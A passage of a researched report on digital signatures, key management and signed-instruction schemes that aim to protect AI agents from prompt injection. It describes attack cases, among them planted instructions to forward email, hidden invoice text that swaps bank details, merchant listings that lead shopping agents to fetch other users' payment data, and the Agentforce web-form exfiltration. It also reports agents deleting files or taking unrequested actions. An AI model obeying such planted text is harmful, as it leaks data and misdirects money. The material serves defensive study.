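In the previous three years, authors had uploaded about 50,000 signatures made with 1,069 different keys. About 30% of the keys weren't on any major public key server. Nearly half of the rest had expired or lacked a valid link to an identity. That left 36% of the keys, about 385, that could support a meaningful check. Even if all 50,000 signatures had been made with those keys, they would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time.

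PyPI was partly responsible for the low number, because it had already removed signatures from its website to discourage people from relying on them. A participant in the discussion *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* recalled that 4% of uploads had carried a signature in 2016. Some authors published signatures elsewhere instead. An OpenStack contributor said in the same discussion that packagers who wanted the project's signatures knew where to find them.

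But hardly anyone was checking the signatures on PyPI. Stufft wrote in a 2016 message, quoted in Warsaw's reply (*PyPI and GPG Signatures*, 2016), that he knew of only one tool that checked them. An author could therefore upload signatures made with an expired key for years without hearing a complaint. PyPI didn't reject them, and the files worked just as well.

### Signing without a lasting key

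PyPI's replacement, which it launched in November 2024, doesn't ask authors to keep a key at all. Many authors already use a service such as GitHub to store their code and build each release. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), from the security company that worked on the design, explains how the service can sign a release too:

1. The author tells PyPI once which project on GitHub, and which automated procedure there, will publish the package. PyPI calls this a trusted publisher.
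2. When the author releases a new version, GitHub runs the procedure and gives it a temporary credential that identifies it.
3. The procedure makes a new key pair and sends the credential to Sigstore, a free public signing service.
4. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate that ties the new public key to that procedure.
5. The procedure signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the file's name and digest.
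6. PyPI checks the attestation and compares the identity in the certificate with the trusted publisher on record.

The private key has no further use after step 5, so authors don't have to store it, remember a passphrase, renew it or copy it to a new laptop. PyPI also refuses any attestation that fails the check. According to PyPI (2024), this rule came from its experience with PGP signatures that nobody could verify.

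Trail of Bits made signing the default in the standard publishing tool for GitHub, so roughly 20,000 projects could start signing without changing anything. According to PyPI (2025), more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025, and 17% of that year's uploads carried an attestation. That is about 660,000 signed files out of 3.9 million new ones, compared with about 50,000 PGP signatures in three years.

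Some programmers disliked that Sigstore replaces the web of trust with central authorities and relies on a handful of providers, as the news site LWN points out. Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, considered this a good trade when he proposed ending PGP signatures on releases of Python itself. PyCoder's Weekly carried his argument that the work of managing keys would move from individual volunteers to professional teams that programmers already trusted with their GitHub accounts.

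Others accused PyPI of favouring GitHub, the first service it supported. William Woodruff, who worked on the project at Trail of Bits, replied that "security at scale means meeting users where they are" (quoted in Willison, *Security means securing people where they are*). By the end of 2025, PyPI accepted attestations from all its trusted publishing services.

The attestation identifies a procedure in a particular project, not the person who wrote the code. As with DKIM, an attacker who takes over the signing system gets a valid signature.

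### Malicious packages in March 2026

PyPI still accepts unsigned packages, and an attack in March 2026 showed the risk. Attackers obtained an upload token for litellm, a popular package for connecting programs to language models, and uploaded versions that stole passwords and other secrets. Users downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI quarantined them, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

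The attackers bypassed litellm's normal release procedure, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*. If the project had been using attestations, the malicious versions would have lacked them. The article argues that some users would then have noticed, because a newer kind of lock file records which identity signed the version a programmer chose. This is trust on first use applied to packages. If the next version is unsigned or comes from a different source, software can stop and prompt the programmer.

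It would have protected only people who used such a file and paid attention to the change. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of litellm installations fetched whatever version was newest. When attestations launched, Python's standard installer didn't check them, and Trail of Bits acknowledged that signatures protect people only if somebody verifies them.

A missing attestation also doesn't prove an attack, since the author might have published by hand that day. As long as more than 80% of uploads are unsigned, PyPI can't reject them without shutting out most of its authors. Omar has the same problem with unsigned invoices. For packages, a lock file at least lets him be strict about those that used to be signed.

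### Messaging apps

Messaging apps manage keys automatically for far more people than any email system does. WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger each have over a billion users, and Clark and colleagues contrast this success with the low uptake of secure email. The apps have succeeded mainly at encryption, and the best of them authenticate messages deniably rather than with an ordinary signature. Like secure email, they still have to get the right key for each person.

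Like iMessage, they solve it by having one company run the app, the accounts and the key directory. The app authenticates every message, so Omar never has to decide what to do about a colleague who forgot to sign. Most users don't compare safety numbers, so in practice they rely on the company to give out the right keys.

Secure email companies such as ProtonMail work in a similar way for email between their own customers. They store each customer's private key locked with the customer's password, so the same key works on a phone and a laptop. Clark and colleagues put the combined users of ProtonMail, Hushmail and Tutanota in the millions. A customer who writes to someone who uses another provider usually has to send a link to a protected message.

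Ruth could send Omar her invoices through an app instead of email, but both firms would have to choose the same app, whereas email works between any two providers. Clark and colleagues add that people use email for different things, including long messages, attachments and archives they can search years later.

### Which conditions matter

| | Who holds the signing key | Who keeps the list of keys | Who checks | What happens to unsigned items |
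|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal PGP | The author | Each recipient | The recipient's program, if it supports PGP | They arrive as usual |
| S/MIME at a large employer | The employee's card, the employer or the mail host | The IT department | Mail programs that the IT department set up | Those from outside usually arrive |
| DKIM and DMARC | The mail server | The domain's owner, in DNS | The recipient's mail provider | Gmail may refuse them from bulk senders |
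| PyPI attestations | The build service, briefly | PyPI | PyPI, at upload | PyPI accepts them |
| Messaging apps | The app | The company | The app | The app doesn't produce them |

In all the successful systems, an organisation keeps the list and software does the checking. The author usually has little or nothing to do with the key. These conditions tend to occur together, so the table can't show how much each one contributes, but changes within a single system give some idea.

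Google's 2024 rules penalized bulk senders that didn't use email authentication, without changing the technology itself. Millions of domains then added authentication records, so a penalty can work, although senders tend to do the minimum that avoids it. PyPI made signing the default and freed authors from managing keys, without penalizing unsigned packages. Signatures went from almost none to 17% of uploads. PyPI also promoted the new system after years of discouraging the old one, so convenience may not explain the whole increase.

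An Android phone won't install an unsigned app, so every developer signs. But this penalty came without help in looking after keys, and many developers have left their private keys where anyone can find them. *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection* (2026) found 11,526 different signing keys in public GitHub repositories, along with the passwords for 6,602 of them. The most common passwords were "android", "password" and "123456". Some of these keys may belong to tests or abandoned apps, but anyone who copied a key still in use could sign an update as its developer.

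None of these successes covers Ruth's situation, in which one person signs a message for someone at another organisation over a system that nobody controls. S/MIME at a large employer identifies the person but seldom works outside the firm. DKIM does work between firms, though without identifying the person who sent the message. A messaging app can identify Ruth's account to Omar only if both use the same company's app.

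### Debian's developers and their keys

Debian is the best counterexample. Its developers hold their own PGP keys and sign the packages they upload. Anyone can use the project's keyring to check the signatures on all uploads, as a contributor explained in the discussion *PEP 458*.

Ordinary people can't be expected to match this. Debian developers are experts who chose to join, and they need a working key to do the work they joined for. The project also keeps the list centrally, and its software checks each upload and rejects unsigned packages. A developer whose key has expired finds out at the next upload, whereas in PyPI's old system they might never have found out.

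Debian's packagers also handle signatures from outside the project, since other authors write much of the software they package. The same experts have been much less careful with these signatures. To check one, a packager has to find the author's public key and add it to a file by hand. Stufft wrote in 2016 that when a check failed, it wasn't unusual for Debian to turn off checking for that project, or to replace the old key with whatever the new one was.

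In a later *Pre-PEP discussion* about ending PGP signatures on Python itself, a Debian packager who had just learned that Debian wasn't checking the signatures on Python's source code promised to fix this. Python is one of the most widely used pieces of software in Debian, and Python's developers had been signing their releases all along.

Debian could fetch the authors' keys automatically, but a participant in *GnuPG signatures on PyPI* saw some value in having packagers handle them manually, because they might notice that a key had changed for no obvious reason. If software simply took the new key from the author's PyPI account, anyone who had broken into that account could supply their own. The argument is sound, but it depends on packagers checking, and by Stufft's account they often accepted the new key without asking why it had changed.

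## Signed-instruction schemes for AI agents

Since 2024, researchers and companies have proposed several ways to make AI agents act only on instructions from authorised people. Most are for one organisation's own staff and software. They assume that somebody has already decided whose keys to accept, which most PGP users never did, and what each person may order.

### A secret word in place of "delete"

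One early proposal used the word "signed" loosely. Suo (2024), in *Signed-Prompt*, suggested replacing sensitive commands with strings of letters that hardly ever occur in ordinary language. Suppose Omar has an assistant that can delete files:

1. Omar types "Delete this file." An encoder, which handles only text from authorised users, changes this to "toeowx this file."
2. The assistant's model has learned to turn "toeowx" into the real deletion command, and plain "delete" into a command that only produces an error.
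3. If the assistant reads an email that says "Delete all messages", the encoder hasn't changed it, so the model outputs the harmless command.

Suo used ChatGPT-4 as the encoder. It made the replacement every time people asked outright for a deletion, whatever the language or wording, and 96.67% of the time when they only implied it, for example by saying they wanted a file to disappear. Suo then built two versions of the assistant, one by giving ChatGPT-4 written instructions and one by retraining a smaller model, ChatGLM-6B. Neither carried out any of the attackers' commands. The ChatGPT-4 version carried out every marked command, while the ChatGLM-6B version carried out 73% to 100% of them, depending on the phrasing.

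"toeowx" works like a password rather than a digital signature. It is the same in every message, so anyone who sees one marked command can write another, whereas a digital signature is valid only for the words its owner signed. Separate software also has no public key with which to check the command. The model has to be given the word and do the checking, and an attacker might trick it into revealing the word. Suo acknowledged that the protection depends on keeping the word secret, but the attackers in the test used only plain commands and never tried to discover it.

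The encoder also has to identify which text came from an authorised user. That is easy when Omar logs in and types into a box, but the scheme can't recognise a genuine request Ruth sends by email.

### Permissions and hashes that software attaches

In *Encrypted Prompt*, Chan (2025) proposed attaching permissions to each user prompt. As *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) describes the method, the developer's software adds a block containing the user's current permissions and a public key. The permissions can depend on which account is logged in or whether the user has entered a password in the last five minutes. Before acting on the model's output, the server looks up the private key for those permissions and checks that the two keys match. An outsider's text can still mislead the model, but it can't add to the permissions. The developer assigns the permissions and the keys,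 and neither shows who wrote a particular sentence.

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader framework that includes "authenticated prompts". Its 18 authors include employees of Google, Meta and Amazon's cloud business. Their software computes a hash from each input's origin, content and metadata, and places it in tags around the input before the model reads it. If the hash later doesn't match the input, the software can reject the input. The paper describes no keys for the people who write the inputs, and mentions linking the hashes to a company's identity records only as a possible extension.

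A hash like this shows that the text hasn't changed since the software labelled it, but not whether the text was malicious when it arrived. In one of their examples, an assistant collects a week's email, including a message that tells it to forward everything to an attacker. The hash covers the whole batch, including the planted instruction. The assistant resists because a separate notice tells the model not to trust anything inside those tags.

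Neelou and colleagues also discuss an invoice with a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. In this example, the hashes give investigators a record, but two other rules provide the protection before any money moves. They stop the agent from scheduling payments by itself and require a person to confirm bank details. Neelou and colleagues report no experiment with the framework.

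Some evidence suggests that relying on the model to follow labels is risky. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested FATH in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*. FATH is an earlier scheme that has the model sort its answer into authorised and unauthorised parts, and then uses only the authorised part. They planted text that caused the model to put the attacker's answer in the authorised part. On question-answering tasks, two versions of this attack succeeded 33% and 54% of the time against GPT-5-Chat.

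### Agents that sign their own prompts

Rajagopalan and Rao moved the check into ordinary software outside the model. An agent often turns one request into several, so a request to analyse quarterly sales might lead it to write "search for revenue in the Q4 report" as a prompt for its next step. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao make each prompt a signed object with five parts:

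- the text
- an identifier
- the parent, meaning the prompt that led to this one
- a policy, which lists what the prompt may and may not do
- a signature over the other four parts and some metadata

Each new prompt also carries the original request, so software can compare the two. Its policy combines the parent's policy with the rules for the tool and the company. The combined policy allows only what all three allow and forbids whatever any of them forbids, with the tightest limit applying. The rules in this example are invented:

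| Source of the rule | Allowed | Forbidden | Payment limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's request | Invoices, purchase orders, bank details | Nothing | $5,000 |
| The payment tool | Invoices, bank details | Nothing | $10,000 |
| The company | Invoices, purchase orders, bank details | Payroll | $2,000 |
| The new prompt | Invoices, bank details | Payroll | $2,000 |

Each step can only remove permissions, so the agent can't regain access to payroll by writing a long series of innocent-looking prompts.

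The agent makes these signatures with its own private key, not Omar's. They show which agent issued a prompt and that nobody has changed it since. The agent works out the first policy from Omar's login, his role and the company's rules. Before a tool acts, a checkpoint looks up the agent's public key in a registry. Rajagopalan and Rao assume that no attacker can compromise this registry.

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) applies the same approach to every exchange between agents, tools and data sources. Each agent, tool and data source registers with a central service and receives its own key pair. Users log in through the company's existing identity system and get keys that expire with the session, and an administrator can immediately revoke any credential. As with PyPI's short-lived keys, nobody has to remember a passphrase or copy a key to a phone.

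They ran 174 test cases covering 11 types of attack. The system blocked every attack and no legitimate operation. But by their own classification, policies stopped 10 of the 11 types, including prompt injection, and cryptography stopped only one. In one of their examples, a planted instruction makes the model request a file of passwords. The request has a valid signature because the model is a registered part of the system. A rule against opening files with "credential" in the name blocks the request. Without a rule covering the file, the request would have gone through, because its signature was valid and a missing policy adds no restrictions in this design.

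*Protecting Context and Prompts* also reports detecting every attack, across six categories, with no false alarms. It doesn't give the number of test cases, and it leaves the full details to appendices promised for later. One category consisted of harmful requests in harmless-sounding words. To catch these, the system used a model to score how far each prompt had drifted from the original request, but the paper classes this layer as advisory. Rajagopalan and Rao describe their biggest limitation as "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that the system depends on how well its policies are written.

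Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform both designs use, so these results are partly a company's account of its own product. The platform has adapters for nine popular agent frameworks and interfaces, which is good evidence that MACAW expects firms to want signed prompts, but not that many firms use them. Neelou and Novikov also work for a security company, Wallarm, and the stated aim of their framework is to become an industry standard.

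### One worksheet from signature to action

Weng and colleagues have a person sign the instructions. Their main example is a quarterly financial report, so suppose that Omar has to prepare one. He writes the task as a worksheet of six blocks:

| Block | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The full instructions in ordinary language, which authorise nothing by themselves |
| 2 | Give the work to a second agent, which handles data |
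| 3 | Retrieve the ledger, payroll and tax records for the first quarter of 2026 |
| 4 | Draft the report, then pause until a finance reviewer has checked it |
| 5 | Retrieve the approved report |
| 6 | Submit it to stakeholders A and B |

Omar signs only once, because his software links the blocks, starting from the end. It marks block 6 as the last, computes a digest of it and adds the digest to block 5. It then computes a digest of block 5, including the addition, and adds that to block 4. It repeats this back to block 1. Finally, it uses Omar's private key to sign the digest of block 1 together with the number of blocks.

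If a forger changes "A and B" to "A and C" in block 6, the block no longer matches the digest in block 5. Correcting that digest changes block 5, which then no longer matches the digest in block 4. The forger eventually reaches the digest of block 1 and can't replace it without Omar's key.

When the agent starts work, software outside the model controls each step:

1. The checker uses Omar's public key to check the signature, and stores the digest of block 1.
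2. It computes a fresh digest of block 1 and compares the two. If they match, it releases the block and stores the digest of block 2 that it finds inside.
3. It checks and releases block 2 in the same way. The later blocks stay locked until the agent has finished this one.
4. The agent proposes an action, such as a database query or an email.
5. The checker compares the tool and its details with the released block. If they fit, it allows the action. If they don't, it blocks the action.

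Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction in the tax records to send the report to an outside address. The agent treats the instruction as genuine and proposes the email at block 6. The checker allows a submission only to A and B, so the report stays inside the firm. Weng and colleagues try to limit what the model can do after it has been fooled, and don't try to prevent it from being fooled.

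The checker needs a suitable rule for comparing each detail. A web address has to match character for character, but the order of a list often doesn't matter. The scheme has a separate rule that counts repeats in such lists, because a comparison that ignores them would treat two identical $50 lines on an invoice as one.

Weng and colleagues also tested whether all these checks were necessary. They swapped two blocks in one copy of a worksheet, altered one byte in another, and added an unsigned block to a third. A version that checked only the opening signature accepted all three. Checking the digests detected the changes, but they concluded that reliable blocking also required comparing every action with its block.

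### The authenticity theorem and its premise

Weng and colleagues prove that an attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting this design's checker to allow an action that doesn't fit a released block. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the private key or find two different texts with the same digest.

The proof goes through what an attacker might try:

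- **Writing a new worksheet.** This requires a forged signature.
- **Changing, adding or removing a block.** This requires a second text with the same digest as the original.
- **Putting instructions outside the worksheet.** These can influence the agent, but they can't release a block, so they authorise nothing.

Under the theorem, an action is unauthorised if it falls outside the released blocks. The theorem doesn't cover whether the signer had any right to order the work. The checker starts with a public key, which is assumed to belong to the right member of staff.

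Weng and colleagues explicitly assume that staff already have certified credentials, that the employer already gives permissions to each role, and that signing keys stay safe. They leave it to future work to connect credentials to roles inside the checker. If a salesman signed a worksheet that retrieves the payroll, the signature and the digests would all be correct, and only the employer's own access rules could stop him. The guarantee therefore depends on somebody having already filled in the trusted-author list correctly.

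The scheme also needs someone to write the steps in advance. Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended agents, such as research and coding assistants, which choose their steps as they go. The scheme might suit an agent that pays routine invoices, but it would not suit one that handles whatever arrives in Omar's inbox.

### How signed worksheets did in tests

Weng and colleagues used AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and prompt injection attacks, to test four models with and without their scheme:

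| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the scheme | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4% → 0% | 83.3% → 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% → 8.3% | 50.0% → 44.4% |
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0% → 0% | 69.4% → 75.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4% → 0% | 58.3% → 58.3% |

Another test used 85 financial tasks in which the attacker left the tool alone but changed the payee or amount, for example by turning an $85 bill payment into $500 for somebody else. Without the scheme, GPT-4o-mini used the attacker's details every time and DeepSeek-Chat did so 51.8% of the time. With the scheme, none of the three models tested used them. However, the signed worksheet already contained the correct payee and amount, so the result shows only that the comparison works, not how an agent would get signed details for a bill that arrived that morning.

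A third test used 30 longer office tasks. With no attack, adding the scheme reduced the number of tasks the agent finished completely from five to four, and its average score for partial progress from 32.8% to 26.9%. When the researchers planted malicious files, the unprotected agent followed them in six of the 30 tasks and the protected agent in none. The drop of one task could be chance, but Weng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the strict matching.

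Checking signatures added almost no delay, taking less than 1.2 milliseconds for a whole worksheet. Under attack, though, the protected agent took about 18 times as long to finish, mostly because it had to plan again after each blocked action.

The signing's contribution is harder to determine. Weng and colleagues compared their scheme with Progent, which restricts an agent's tools through written rules and has no signed instructions. With a capable model, Kimi 2.6, both stopped every attack. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, some attacks got past Progent because the models wrote rules that were too loose. The worksheet's main advantage may therefore be that a person set the permissions beforehand. The signature then keeps anyone else from changing them.

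### Who supplies the keys and permissions

| Scheme | What marks an instruction as genuine | Who maintains the keys and permissions | How Ruth could give an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suo's secret words | A word that the encoder inserts | The developer | By logging in as an authorised user |
| Chan's Encrypted Prompt | Permissions and a key that software attaches | The developer | By logging in |
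| Neelou and colleagues' A2AS | A hash that software attaches | Nobody, since authors have no keys | She couldn't, because the agent treats outside text as untrusted |
| Rajagopalan and Rao's two designs | The key of an agent, tool or session | Administrators, through a registry and a store of policies | Through an account in the customer's identity system |
| Weng and colleagues' worksheets | A staff member's signature | The employer's existing systems | She couldn't, unless the employer gave her staff credentials |

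Rajagopalan and Rao's scheme has the most complete key management, with a registry that creates, distributes and revokes keys for agents and tools. For people's keys, the designs mostly rely on whatever system the employer already has. That is reasonable inside a firm with an IT department, where S/MIME has also done well. Suo suggests giving each user a different set of secret words, but doesn't explain how to replace a set that has leaked.

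None of this gives Omar's firm a way to recognise Ruth's own key. The firm could create an account for her, as many large companies already do for suppliers. Its agent would then accept instructions from that account without anyone checking a PGP fingerprint. But if 40 of Harrow Paper's customers did the same, Ruth would have 40 accounts to manage. The firm could instead add her existing public key to its registry. Somebody would first have to confirm that the key was hers, and these schemes offer no way to do that beyond the phone calls, certificate authorities and directories that email users already had.

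Permissions are a separate problem. The policy store in *Authenticated Workflows* does much the same job as the database of permitted actions that Blaze and colleagues described in 1996. Rajagopalan and Rao reduce the number of policies that have to be written by letting a team inherit its department's rules and a department inherit the company's. They calculate that user policies then grow logarithmically with the number of users, and resource policies grow in proportion to the number of resources. An outside supplier doesn't fit neatly into that hierarchy, so somebody would still have to decide what Ruth may do.

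### Valid signatures on bad decisions

An agent with a perfect list of authors still has to read unsigned material. In the AgentDojo tests, 8.3% of attacks succeeded against the protected GPT-4o-mini, all of them in one travel task where the attacker only wanted the agent to mention a particular hotel. The agent did so without using any forbidden tool, and the scheme doesn't control what an agent writes. Similarly, false figures in the tax records could end up in Omar's quarterly report, and the checker would let the agent send it to A and B because block 6 allows that.

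A genuine credential can also authorise a harmful action. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a checker outside the model that accepted only authenticated records and limited each one to certain files. It rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, unsigned or copies of old ones, and the agent never deleted a file outside the limits. But when the bad instruction came from an intermediary with a valid token, the agent deleted files within the limits in 31 of 42 trials. Leong notes that the perfect scores confirm only that fixed rules worked as written. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for signing robots' missions, likewise states that a signature doesn't prove that a mission is safe or correctly written, and doesn't prevent misuse if the signed permissions are too broad.

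In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets AI agents shop for people, every purchase has three signatures. The user signs a statement of what they want, such as a particular running shoe in size 10, the merchant signs the shopping cart, and the user's digital wallet signs the payment. AP2 therefore handles keys from outside the buyer's own organisation, unlike most of the schemes above.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, investigated what a dishonest merchant could do with the text of a product listing. They didn't attack the signatures. They tested three kinds of misleading text on the low-cost Google models that AP2's sample agents use:

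- In 90% of attempts, the agent looked up another user's payment details.
- In 56%, it put together a cart that didn't match what the user had seen.
- In 73.3%, it chose a more expensive product after reading a single factual claim, for example about stock.

In the last case the text contained no instruction for a filter to detect. The product was really on sale at that price, the cart matched the listing, and every signature was valid. The method worked to some extent on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tried. They also tried two models from other companies, and on one of them it worked only 1.2% of the time. Training can apparently help, then, but a buyer has no easy way to know which models resist the method.

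According to AP2's security document, "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", and the protocol relies on limits in the signed documents, such as a maximum price or a list of permitted payees. But Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for purchases with the user present left those limits out, and that the software treated an empty list of limits as having no violations. A trusted-author list could fail in the same way if it recorded Ruth's key correctly but left her permissions blank.

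Louck and colleagues built a defence that compares the cart with the listing and ties each request for payment details to the user who started the session. It blocked the first two kinds of attack without rejecting any legitimate purchases. It couldn't identify the third, because nothing in the cart was inconsistent. For that kind, it could only ask the user to confirm any spending they hadn't authorised, and it could skip the question if the user had set a budget at the start.

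Ruth could be an honest but misled signer too. Suppose a fraudster posing as her finance director tells her that Harrow Paper has changed banks, and she passes on the new account number in a signed email. Omar's software holds the request for review, so he phones her to ask whether the email is genuine, and she truthfully says it is.

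## Who would keep a trusted-author list up to date

Omar's agent can safely act on Ruth's signed invoices only while her entry on the firm's list is correct. Someone has to create that entry and update it whenever she gets a new key, job or employer. No published study seems to have tested whether people would do this for an AI agent. The closest evidence comes from lists people already keep, such as lists of the keys that open a company's servers or the apps that can read a Google account.

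### Five recurring jobs

| Job | When it comes up | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Admit an author | The firm takes on a supplier, or a supplier hires somebody | The agent ignores the newcomer's genuine instructions |
| Set permissions | An author joins the list or changes jobs | Narrow limits hold up work, and wide ones let a thief do more |
| Replace a key | A key expires, or its owner loses it or fears a theft | Genuine messages fail the check, or a thief's messages keep passing it |
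| Remove a leaver | An author quits, or the firm drops the supplier | A former employee can still instruct the agent |
| Handle unsigned but legitimate requests | Ruth writes from a borrowed phone | A genuine invoice goes unpaid |

Omar will soon find out if he forgets to add Ruth's colleague Leo, because Leo will phone to ask why he hasn't been paid. Omar won't get a complaint if a key still works two years after its owner left. A busy person will therefore tend to add new authors promptly and leave old ones in place, so the list grows longer and less accurate.

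### 700 changes a year

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a firm has 200 suppliers, and five people at each may instruct its agent, which makes 1,000 authors. They replace their keys every two years, and each year a fifth of them leave and hand over to a successor. The number of changes is:

**200 × 5 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 700 a year**

Of these changes, 500 replace an author's key and 200 replace an author who has left. Each of the 700 brings a key that nobody at the firm has seen before. In the test by Vaziripour and colleagues, people took about 11 minutes to find and complete a key comparison. At that rate, the checks would take the firm 128 hours a year, more than three working weeks. Omar's own firm, with 120 authors, would have 84 changes a year, about seven a month.

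If each supplier had a single key, the firm would have only 200 × 0.5 = 100 changes a year. Harrow Paper would deal with Ruth's departure itself, and the customer's list would stay the same. But the customer couldn't tell Ruth from Leo, and a thief with the one key could act for the whole company. The figure of 100 also assumes that the key stays on a server. If five people at each supplier had copies, one of them would leave about once a year and the supplier would need a new key each time, giving 200 changes instead of 100.

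The firm could also list Ruth's address and an accepted certificate authority (CA) instead of her exact key. The list then wouldn't need to change when she renewed her S/MIME certificate, so the only updates left would be for the 200 leavers. The firm would be relying on the CA not to issue a certificate for her address to anyone else.

### Refusing unsigned requests

At the German university that Stransky and colleagues studied, 2.8% of emails were signed. If a firm's incoming email had the same rate, an agent that refused unsigned messages would accept at most 28 of every 1,000 emails, and fewer if some of the signers weren't on the list.

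That is close to a worst case. Much of a firm's email contains no instructions, and the agent can still read an unsigned message as information. The firm can also tell its suppliers to sign their invoices.

Even a high signing rate leaves many invoices to review, though. Suppose suppliers send 20,000 genuine invoices a year and sign 95% of them, while fraudsters send ten unsigned ones. The agent would hold the 1,010 unsigned invoices for a person to check, and about one in 100 would be fraudulent. A reviewer who has just approved 80 genuine invoices in a row may not check the next one carefully.

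### Households

A household might need to list only the agent's owner, a partner and perhaps an accountant. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps, already has this kind of list. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, the agent sends a code to any unknown person who messages it directly and ignores them until the owner approves the code. The code expires after an hour, but the documentation mentions no end date for the approval.

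OpenClaw recognises people by their chat accounts instead of by signatures, so nobody has to manage keys, but it still has to recognise the right account. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examined 470 security advisories filed against the program between January and April 2026. Of these, 119 concerned the part that receives messages, which has 15 connections to chat services. A recurring cause was that the software identified senders by details that could change on the chat service. If a list identifies Ruth by a name that anyone can adopt, a stranger can take over her permissions without stealing anything.

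A list can also have surprising defaults. On OpenClaw, an empty list leaves a channel effectively open for typed commands, though an owner who cleared the list might expect the agent to obey nobody. Xobni's *Trusted Senders* describes a list of email addresses for agents that have their own inboxes. When the owner adds an address, every past email from it immediately counts as trusted. This is convenient if Leo sent an invoice last week, before anyone had approved him, but any earlier message from a fraudster that the system attributes to Leo's address would also become trusted.

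Most people don't seem to review such lists once they have made them. In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked 214 people to look at the apps that had access to their Google accounts. Of these, 79% said they rarely or never reviewed the apps. After seeing the list, 95% said they would want a reminder at least once a year.

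People who want reminders may not act on them, and the participants were younger than the general population. But they seemed able to decide once somebody showed them the list. They were much more likely to want to keep an app if they had used it recently, and Balash and colleagues suggest revoking access automatically after a period of disuse. An agent's list could likewise suspend authors who haven't written for a while, although an accountant who writes every April might then have to ask for approval every year.

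The closest test with an AI agent comes from Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* It involved 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action, and a second had an AI model review the actions. The third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories:

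- spending money
- sending or publishing information
- deleting something
- accessing private information

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was about to act. People then approved many actions they should have stopped. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, 133 had a person's approval and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The group blocked a smaller share of unwanted actions than the group that judged every action, by 20 percentage points, and than with the automated reviewer, by 14.5 points. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

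These rules covered kinds of action, not authors, and nobody had to maintain them for longer than a simulated day. People might also be more decisive about authors, since it is easier to decide in advance whether a partner may instruct the agent than whether the agent may spend money. But if Omar wrote "ask me" beside every supplier, his list would be accurate and he would still have to judge each request himself.

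### Firms

Firms can assign someone to maintain the list, but this hasn't kept other lists of keys in order. *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements* (Ylonen, 2019) describes the lists of public keys that servers accept for SSH logins. Like a trusted-author list, each one ties keys to permissions, and software checks it every time a key is used. Ylonen, who created SSH, reports that about 90% of the authorised keys at several large financial institutions were unused, because nobody had removed them when people left or access was no longer needed.

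Some firms had several million authorised keys, many times their number of employees. Some of the keys were 10 to 20 years old, and about a tenth gave administrator access. Ylonen estimated that only one or two of the dozens of large enterprises he knew of could have replaced their keys in a reasonable time after a break-in.

His company sells software for managing these keys, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the problem, and its customers may have worse lists than other firms. An unused key may also have a purpose, such as emergency use. Yet even some banks, which have money, regulators and security staff, had let that many keys accumulate. According to Ylonen, many organisations "do not want to know", because security rules would then oblige them to act.

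SSH keys never expire, so they are easier to forget than an entry like Ruth's, which ends on 31 December 2027. An end date means that somebody must eventually review the entry or lose the service. But Ylonen warns that expiring certificates cause outages unless a firm renews them in time. After an outage or two, an administrator may start setting end dates far in the future.

Dozens of large firms were following a standard procedure to clean up their SSH keys. They looked for every key, monitored which ones people used, removed the unused ones, and gave each remaining key an owner. The procedure covered access within an organisation but not between organisations, so a firm could follow it carefully and still have no way to learn that Ruth had left Harrow Paper.

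Permissions are difficult to maintain even when everyone on the list is an employee. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw's rules for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, which have a complicated order of priority. An audit can miss a mistake because the rule is valid but doesn't match what the user intended. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. That suggests people will check less closely after months of invoices without a problem.

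Designers have also paid more attention to setting permissions than to changing them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents let users change permissions over time, but the proposals largely overlooked this.

### Trusted domains that expire

A firm could avoid tracking individual authors by trusting a supplier's whole domain, but domains go out of date too. In 2025, the security company Noma found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent for sales and customer service. The attack worked like this:

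1. The attacker fills in a company's web enquiry form and hides instructions in it.
2. The agent processes the enquiry and follows the hidden instructions as well.
3. It looks up confidential sales information.
4. It sends the information to a domain that the attacker controls.

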